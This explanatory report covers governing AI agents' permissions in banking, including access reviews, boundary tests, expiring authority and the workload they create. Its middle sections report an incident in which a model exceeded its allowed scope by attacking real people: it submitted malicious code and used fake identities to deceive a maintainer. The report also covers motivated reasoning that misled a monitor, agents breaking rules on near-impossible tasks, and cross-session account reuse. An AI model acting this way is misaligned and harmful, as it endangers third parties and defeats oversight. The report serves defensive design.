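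Scheduled reviews are slow to remove permissions that an agent no longer needs. If changes happen evenly through the year, an unneeded permission lasts an average of six months under annual reviews and three months under half-yearly ones. A review triggered by the change could remove it the same day.

But a triggered review never starts if nobody detects the change. Chen and colleagues tried an automatic check, which compared tools' answers with earlier ones, on the seven tools that had drifted without a change in version number, and it caught only three. For three of the four it missed, the researchers had recorded only one test request, too few to reveal the difference.

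Scheduled reviews can catch what the triggers miss, such as an owner who moved without telling anyone or a temporarily raised limit that nobody lowered. They work better if the reviewer compares the record with the live system, because a record can have every field filled in and still be out of date.

Expiry dates make the schedule harder to ignore. If the refund permission ends on 3 September unless the owner renews it, forgetting to renew it blocks refunds instead of leaving an unneeded permission in place. Hsu and colleagues suggest a similar option, in which a profile lapses after a set number of days unless the firm reconfirms it. The bank would need to warn owners well in advance, because otherwise it would first learn of a missed renewal from unhappy customers.

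### Testing both sides of the boundary

After a change, permitted work must still succeed and forbidden work must fail. For version 3.3 of the refund tool, the tests might include these:

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Refund a £100 duplicate fee to the account charged | Paid |
| Refund £100.01 | Refused |
| Refund £80 to another account through "pay to" | Refused |
| Refund £20 to a customer who is not in the conversation | Refused |
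| Refund £80 in propose mode | Drafted only |
| Refund £80 after a manager has withdrawn the permission | Refused |

The testers should send the forbidden requests straight to the enforcement point. If they only ask the agent to make these requests, the model may decline, and the test will appear to pass even if the enforcement point would have allowed them. They should also run the permitted cases through the agent, since a new model may format a correct refund request in a way that the rules reject.

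Labels such as "read only" need testing too. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* reports that version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a tool server for databases, changed a database while in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 rejected the same request in all five runs. If a bank rolled back to the older version after a faulty update, the flaw would return, so the bank should repeat the tests after a rollback.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested a withdrawn permission by having an agent complete a task, changing the setting to "deny", and repeating the request in a new session. The researchers also set Claude's creation of email drafts to "Needs approval", but a logged request showed that no approval was required. Checking only the settings page would have missed this mismatch.

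Testing requests one at a time can also miss problems. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, addresses cases in which widening a permission blocks legitimate work. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, one to refund Ana and one to refund Ben, and the enforcement point uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens Ana's permission to cover either customer, a refund to Ben may use it up. The agent then has only Ben's permission left and can't refund Ana. Each refund would pass if tested alone, so only a test that runs both, with Ben's first, would reveal the fault.

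No bank can test every sequence. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, reaches the same conclusion for clinical trials and recommends choosing tests by risk. The tests should cover typical work, boundary cases, foreseeable misuse, and rare failures with serious consequences. For the refund agent, this means running more tests for payments to the wrong account than for badly worded apologies.

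### Removing permissions that logs show as unused

Many organisations use their activity logs to look for excess permissions, of which there are usually many. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one supplier's analysis of several cloud services, in which people and programs used only 1% of their permissions.

Google Cloud offers a tool for keeping an account's permissions accurate. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, the tool compares the permissions an account holds with those it used over, at most, the last 90 days. A model then predicts which unused permissions the account will probably need, and the tool recommends removing the rest. A person has to review and apply each recommendation. Google Cloud's *recommender best practices* warns that Google can't guarantee that removing a permission will never block access somebody needs.

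The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose the refund agent needs a certain permission in one case out of 500, and the bank checks a log of 1,000 independent cases. The probability that the log contains no use of it is

(1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

The bank would need to log about 2,300 cases to bring the chance of missing such a permission below 1%. An agent may also have several permissions that are rarely needed. If it has ten, each needed independently in one case out of 500, the chance that the 1,000-case log misses at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.135)¹⁰, or about 77%.

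Logging more cases doesn't help when an agent needs a permission only at certain times of year, as with the annual fees. From early May until the next January, a 90-day log will contain no record of this work. The bank can solve this more easily with a business calendar than with a longer log. It lists year-end, tax and other seasonal jobs, and either exempts their permissions from removal or switches them on only for the weeks when the agent needs them.

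Emergencies are unpredictable, so the permissions needed for them should not be kept or removed based on usage. A bank can move these permissions out of the agent's everyday scope into an emergency role that someone has to activate. The agent then holds them only while the role is active, and nobody deletes them for lack of use.

The owner should review the remaining permissions on the removal list, with the recorded reasons to hand. If owners recognised 80% of the needed permissions missing from the log, the 13.5% error would fall to 2.7%, assuming they reviewed the list properly. An owner who receives a list of 300 technical names will probably approve it or ignore it.

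Logs can also make an unneeded permission look necessary. Google's tool never recommends removing a permission that the account used in the last 90 days. If a new model starts opening other customers' accounts to compare fees, the log will show regular use, and the tool won't recommend removing that permission even though the bank needs to remove it.

Experiments can provide better evidence than logs of which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the instruction files that coding agents read. Its software runs a task in a sandbox with all the permissions that the file requests, then again without one of them. It first confirms that the removal reduces access, because another permission may grant the same access. If both results pass the same tests, the task did not need that permission. The method flagged all 314 malicious files in the trial and wrongly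 flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file.

An experiment shows only which permissions the tested task needs, so testing monthly fees alone would make the January permission wrongly appear unnecessary. But a bank can run the January task in a sandbox in June instead of waiting until January for it to appear in a log.

### Who can widen a permission, and when does it end?

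If the refund agent encounters a £180 duplicate charge, it can write a request for a higher limit, but it shouldn't decide the outcome. The agent's owner is also a poor choice to decide alone, because a higher limit means fewer interruptions for the owner's team. The payments risk manager who approved the £100 limit is better placed to decide.

Not every increase needs that manager's approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a fixed ceiling on an agent's authority, like the one that contains a model's task limits. Software can lower the agent's authority when conditions worsen and later restore it, up to that ceiling. If a fraud alert cut the refund limit to £50, software could return it to £100 after the alert ended, but a person would have to decide whether to raise it to £200. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated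 broker, so its value in a real firm is unknown.

For temporary increases, FINOS recommends human approval, a log entry, and automatic removal after a set time or when the task ends. The DORA rules also require firms to grant emergency access only as needed and to withdraw access without undue delay once it is no longer necessary. The bank can make this easier by leaving the £100 limit in place and adding a separate £500 permission that expires on Friday, so nobody has to remember to restore the old limit.

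An agent can still make a payment after its permission expires if the action is already under way. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent's authority changed after it had prepared an action but before it completed it. When a GPT model received no signal of the change, it completed the action in 25 of 36 runs. When it had a tool for checking the status of the approval, the number fell to 2.

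Two in 36 is still too many for payments, so the enforcement point has to make the final check. In Shajari's example, a trading order is approved under version 41 of the agent's authority and waits in a queue. The agent's trading limit then falls, and the version number becomes 42. The enforcement point rejects the order because it carries the old number. It would also reject a refund that was waiting when the £500 permission expired.

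### How the workload grows

The number of entries to review grows with the product of agents, modes and tools. A bank with 40 agents, three modes for each and 25 tools in each mode would have

40 × 3 × 25 = 3,000 entries

Reviewing all 3,000 permission entries twice a year takes 6,000 checks, or 1,000 hours at ten minutes each. If 2% of the entries changed each month, reviewing only the changes would take 720 checks a year, or 120 hours.

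Shared tools reduce the work further. If all 40 agents use the same 25 tools, those 720 checks come from about six tool updates a year, each affecting 120 entries. One specialist can study each update once, and the owners then only need to decide whether it matters for their agents. The bank should still have owners make this decision, because a "pay to" field that is dangerous for the refund agent may be what an agent that pays suppliers needs.

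Even a well-designed filter can send people too many approval requests. Ameur and colleagues say that their 645 requests over 21 months could still lead people to approve without reading, and they did not measure how many a user would consider unnecessary. Hsu and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a harmless but incorrect proposal, which the system blocks if the reviewer approves it.

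For platforms on which employees build their own agents, they propose a shared profile that caps every agent's permissions. The firm tests the common controls once, and most individual profiles can then be generated automatically from the platform's settings. But a serious fault in the shared profile invalidates every profile based on it. A bank with thousands of agents could not review them all immediately, so it should decide beforehand which would stop and which could continue in propose mode.

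## What do correct permissions fail to prevent, and what do they cost?

A bank can keep every permission correct and still lose money through its agents, because a harmful request may satisfy every rule. Tighter rules prevent some of this harm but also block legitimate work, and specialists disagree about how much of an agent's flexibility is worth giving up.

### Permitted actions with bad reasons

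Suppose a company's treasury agent may move up to £50,000 a day between the company's own accounts. A lender checks one of those accounts on the last day of each month and can recall its loan if the balance is below £100,000. The company has instructed the agent to keep it within the terms of the loan. On 31 March the balance is £70,000, so the agent moves in £40,000 that the company needs for wages, and on 1 April it moves the money back. Both transfers are within the limit, but when the lender checks the account, the company looks healthier than it is.

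The enforcement point receives two account numbers and an amount. The same transfer would be proper if the company had a large bill to pay from that account on 1 April, so the enforcement point would also need the transfer's purpose. The company could require a stated purpose for each transfer, but the model would write it. A rule against returning money within three days would block this transfer, but would also stop the agent from reversing a mistaken one.

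### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, showed how far the effects of an agent's bad choices can spread when it has open network access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which seven models had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the set-up differed from publicly available products.

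In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

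AISI's network already let the agents reach the internet, so none of them broke out of its test environment. AISI had not expected them to use this access to target strangers, and had not told them not to. The incident therefore involved a gap in the permissions as well as bad choices by the models. A bank could leave a similar gap if it gave an agent a web browser to look up suppliers' addresses and the browser could also send messages.

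AISI is building finer network controls for these tests and will require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

Later experiments support that view. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation and added facts to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of these facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

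They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-5.5 never did, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or scope, so it might have behaved worse with fewer obstacles. Anthropic's newer models also rarely or never did, but they recognised alignment tests more often, which makes their results hard to interpret. All these tests involved cybersecurity, so the rates don't show how often a refund agent would misbehave.

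### Permitted actions based on false information

Suppose a bank lets an agent raise a customer's credit limit by up to £500 if the customer's regular income has risen by a fifth. The bank's software mislabels a one-off £3,000 bonus as monthly pay. The agent reads the record and raises the limit, as its permissions allow, and the customer can now borrow more than they can repay.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source with the authority to approve it. This distinction would prevent a sentence in a customer's letter from authorising a higher limit. It wouldn't help with the bonus, because an income record is a proper source of evidence, even though this one is wrong. The bank could catch the error by waiting for a second month's pay before raising any limit, but that would also delay every honest applicant.

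An organisation can also mislead its own agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A working network block would have kept them offline, as their instructions said they were.

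An agent can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate records. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 stated that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often based this on a project file written for AI coding assistants, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument they identified, from any of the models, supported the same conclusion. They think Mythos 5 was engaging in a form of "motivated reasoning", though they call their evidence about its causes indirect.

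For the credit agent, the bank could use ordinary software to calculate the rise in income from the payments, instead of asking the model whether the customer can afford more debt. The model would then have less opportunity to rationalize a higher limit, although the calculation would still depend on correct labels.

### Permitted actions that are harmful together

Suppose the finance team's agent may update suppliers' bank details and pay approved suppliers up to £1,000 at a time. A fraudster posing as the electricity company emails a new account number. The agent updates the record and then pays the £900 electricity bill, which sends the money to the fraudster. Both actions are within the agent's permissions, and neither would have caused the loss alone.

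Accountants have long dealt with this through separation of duties, which means that whoever changes payment details cannot also make the payment. The company could divide the work between two agents that cannot instruct each other. It could also block payments to a changed account until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

Such rules work only for combinations that somebody has foreseen. An agent with 25 tools has 300 pairs of tools and 2,300 groups of three, before counting differences in call order or arguments. Most are harmless, but the company could not review them all.

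Combinations of information are even harder to control. Suppose an investment bank's agent is allowed to read bankers' calendars, their travel bookings and the names of companies on new legal files. From these it infers that one company is about to buy another, a fact that appears in no single record. If it includes this in a note to clients, it may disclose inside information, even though the bank allowed it to read every source and write the note.

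Surapani and colleagues compared their seven requirements for authorising agents with ten families of security mechanisms and found that limits on such combinations were the least satisfied. Eight families did nothing to limit combined information. The other two, information-flow control (which restricts where data may go) and provenance tokens (which record how an action came about), helped partially. None of the mechanisms calculated how much an agent had learned in total and compared that with what its task required. A check on each call therefore finds nothing wrong, and only a later audit can reveal the problem.

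They consider this gap different in kind from the others. Several of the other requirements already have mechanisms that work within one organisation, and mainly lack common standards or a way to work across organisations. Limiting what combined information can reveal would need a new way to reason about whole sequences of actions. Database researchers met a related problem when they found that a series of harmless-looking statistical queries could expose a protected record. Their remedies, such as auditing queries or adding random noise to the answers, do not transfer easily to an agent that combines emails, calendars and documents. People also often want an agent because it can combine sources, so a strict limit would make it less useful.

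Zhou and Zhang survey systems that can already reject some combinations. One tracks session history and budgets, and refuses prohibited sequences of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system decides on requests one at a time. Others check the order of calls or trace values from one call to the next. An organisation can use these systems to block only the dangerous combinations it has identified. They could enforce the finance team's rule about changed bank details, but they would probably not protect the investment bank, because nobody would have thought to write a rule about calendars, travel and legal files.

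A monitor that examines only the history of one session may also miss connections between sessions. In the AISI test, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with agents in other runs, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

### The cost of refused work

The cloud network whose agents Malik and colleagues described wrongly refused 0.3% of operations. That sounds negligible, but an agent may need many operations to finish one task. If refusals are independent and the task needs 20 operations, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is

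1 − 0.997²⁰ ≈ 5.8%

A task with 100 operations has about a 26% chance of at least one refusal. In practice, refusals probably cluster around a few badly written rules, which would interrupt fewer tasks but could make some kinds of task impossible. A bank also can't use one company's figure for network operations to predict refusals for refunds or loans.

Checking a permission takes little time, but a refusal can cause a long delay. If an agent preparing a report overnight asks for an extra permission at 7 pm and the only person who can grant it arrives at 9 am, the agent waits 14 hours. The company could keep a manager on call, which costs money, or grant the permission in advance, which gives the agent more access than it needs on most nights.

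Engineering effort is harder to measure. Someone has to write, test and maintain each rule, and existing tools may need changes before they can supply the information the rule depends on. The credit lender had to change and retest every tool just to attach a case number. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations of these controls to also report the effort of writing policies.

If approved agents are too restricted to be useful, employees may build their own. Surapani and colleagues call unregistered agents "shadow agents", warn that heavy governance drives people towards them, and recommend making the approved route easier to use than the unapproved one. A shadow agent might run on an employee's own permissions or a shared key, which makes its actions hard to trace. Unless the approved route is easier, a bank that restricts its official agent very tightly could end up with more excess access,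 in places its access reviews don't cover.

An impossible task may also encourage the agent itself to look for a way round its limits. In several AISI runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to treat the challenge as unsolvable by permitted means. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. The difficulty of the task can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with all the instructions they needed. Still, a bank should give a blocked agent a legitimate way to finish, such as handing the case to an employee.

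### Approvals given without thought

Asking a person to decide avoids some wrongful refusals, but Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead people to approve mechanically and to choose broad "remember my approval" settings. The researchers give no figures for how often either happens. An employee who chooses such a setting to save time in effect widens the agent's permissions.

A simple calculation shows why fewer requests could catch more mistakes. Suppose a refund agent produces 200 proposals a day, and an employee who has to approve them all notices 30% of the wrong ones. If the employee saw only the 20 riskiest proposals, they might notice 90% of the wrong ones among them. If those 20 included 80% of all the wrong refunds, the employee would catch

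0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of the day's mistakes. These numbers are invented, but on the same assumptions the shorter list does better as long as it contains more than a third of the wrong refunds. The bank would therefore need to measure how well it picks out risky proposals, for example by having someone carefully check a random sample of the other 180.

Zhou and Zhang describe systems that reduce approval requests by applying a user's saved rules first and asking only about calls the rules do not approve. Other systems predict what the user would choose. Saved rules are easier to inspect, but each one is another permission that can go out of date. Predictive systems adapt to new cases, but they may learn from approvals the user gave without reading the request.

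An agent can also try to deceive the person giving approval. Mythos 5 used its fake identities to make it look as if other people supported the malicious code. The maintainer still refused, and a suspicious member of the public opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A bank can make deception harder by showing approvers evidence from systems the agent cannot edit, such as the original account number and the date it last changed.

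### Fixed workflows or flexible agents?

Some specialists prefer fixed workflows for consequential tasks. Ordinary software sets the order of the steps, and a model does only the parts that need judgement, such as working out what a customer is requesting in a letter. The credit lender's sub-agents worked in a fixed order, and Malik and colleagues' agents had to pass network changes to pre-tested procedures. Fixed workflows limit the routes through a task, so the organisation can test them and has far fewer combinations of actions to worry about.

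Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this position in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework they wrote at Australia's Gradient Institute for the national government. They observe that agents do best in fields such as programming, where software can check the output and errors surface quickly. Agents struggle more where only a qualified person can judge the work, or where early mistakes compound. They also note that many jobs need consistent success over repeated attempts, which is a stricter test than being able to succeed. A payment to the wrong account may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains, so payments are a poor place for an agent to experiment.

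Critics of rigid limits argue that they remove the reason for using an agent. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent can try another strategy when the first one fails. If every step is fixed, it can't, and conventional software might do the job more cheaply. For example, an agent investigating suspected fraud has to trace the money to identify which accounts it needs to examine, so a list fixed in advance would either omit some of them or include nearly every account.

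The framework helps show where each position is stronger. It divides deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may agree on common rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority. For open environments, it covers two settings, "Lock down the operating scope" and general-purpose agents under polycentric governance, in which rules emerge from many sources.

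Suppose a company uses an agent to answer invoice questions from unknown suppliers' agents on the internet. With narrow permissions, it could confirm that an invoice has arrived and give the payment date, but not change bank details or promise early payment. The case for narrow limits is strong here because the company can't inspect the other agents or discipline their owners, but it can restrict its own agent. The main drawback is that employees have to handle unusual disputes.

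A locked-down scope suits the company less well if its electricity supplier closes and must be replaced by Friday. The agent has to visit websites and compare offers that nobody could have listed in advance. This justifies letting the agent search widely but not letting it sign contracts freely, so the company could keep signing and payment in a fixed workflow that requires an employee's approval. The search would also need limits, since the AISI incident began with network access and no power to make payments. For example, the agent might read public pages without access to confidential records, while an employee sends its questions to suppliers.

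Fixed workflows therefore seem better for steps that are hard to undo, and flexible agents for finding and comparing information. The division is less clear when reading the information is itself harmful, as it often is with medical records. A hospital could let an agent search published research freely but use a fixed workflow to retrieve a patient's file.

### What other controls add

A transaction limit caps the damage from a bad decision that passes every other check. How much the organisation finally loses also depends on how quickly it notices and whether it can reverse the action. Suppose the finance team's agent begins sending its full daily limit to a fraudster. If the company holds each payment before releasing it, can't recover money after release, and stops the agent as soon as it detects the fraud, the most it can lose is

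loss = daily limit × (days to detect − days held)

with a minimum of zero. The table gives some examples.

| Daily limit | Days to detect | Days held | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 5 | 0 | £10,000 |
| £2,000 | 5 | 1 | £8,000 |
| £2,000 | 1 | 0 | £2,000 |
| £2,000 | 1 | 1 | £0 |
| £500 | 5 | 0 | £2,500 |

Holding payments for a day prevents the whole loss if monitoring detects the problem within that day, but saves little if detection takes five days. The hold also delays payment to every honest supplier by a day, so the company might hold only payments to new or recently changed accounts.

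Fast monitoring is hard. The unsanctioned behaviour in the AISI test took place between 25 and 28 July. General security monitoring revealed it by flagging unusual data transfers, and staff contained it within about an hour of discovering it. AISI says that a monitor designed to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Searching records afterwards can take much longer. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in its own tests but missed a set from tests with internet access. It found the fourth incident, from January, only after coming across those transcripts in August.

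A monitor that relies on the model's explanations may also be misled by them. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning appeared to justify what it did. For the finance agent, a better monitor would compare payments with independent records and raise an alert when a supplier's account number changes shortly before a payment.

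Human review is most useful for judging an action's purpose, which an enforcement point can rarely do. A treasurer who saw the £40,000 arrive on 31 March and leave on 1 April would probably recognise what the agent was doing. The treasurer could review a few large month-end transfers properly, but not every movement between accounts.

These controls protect much less against disclosure. If the refund agent sends a stranger the record of a customer's payments to a clinic, a refund limit does not apply, and an alert comes too late because the disclosure cannot be undone. To prevent it, the bank has to remove the agent's access to such records or its ability to send them outside the bank.
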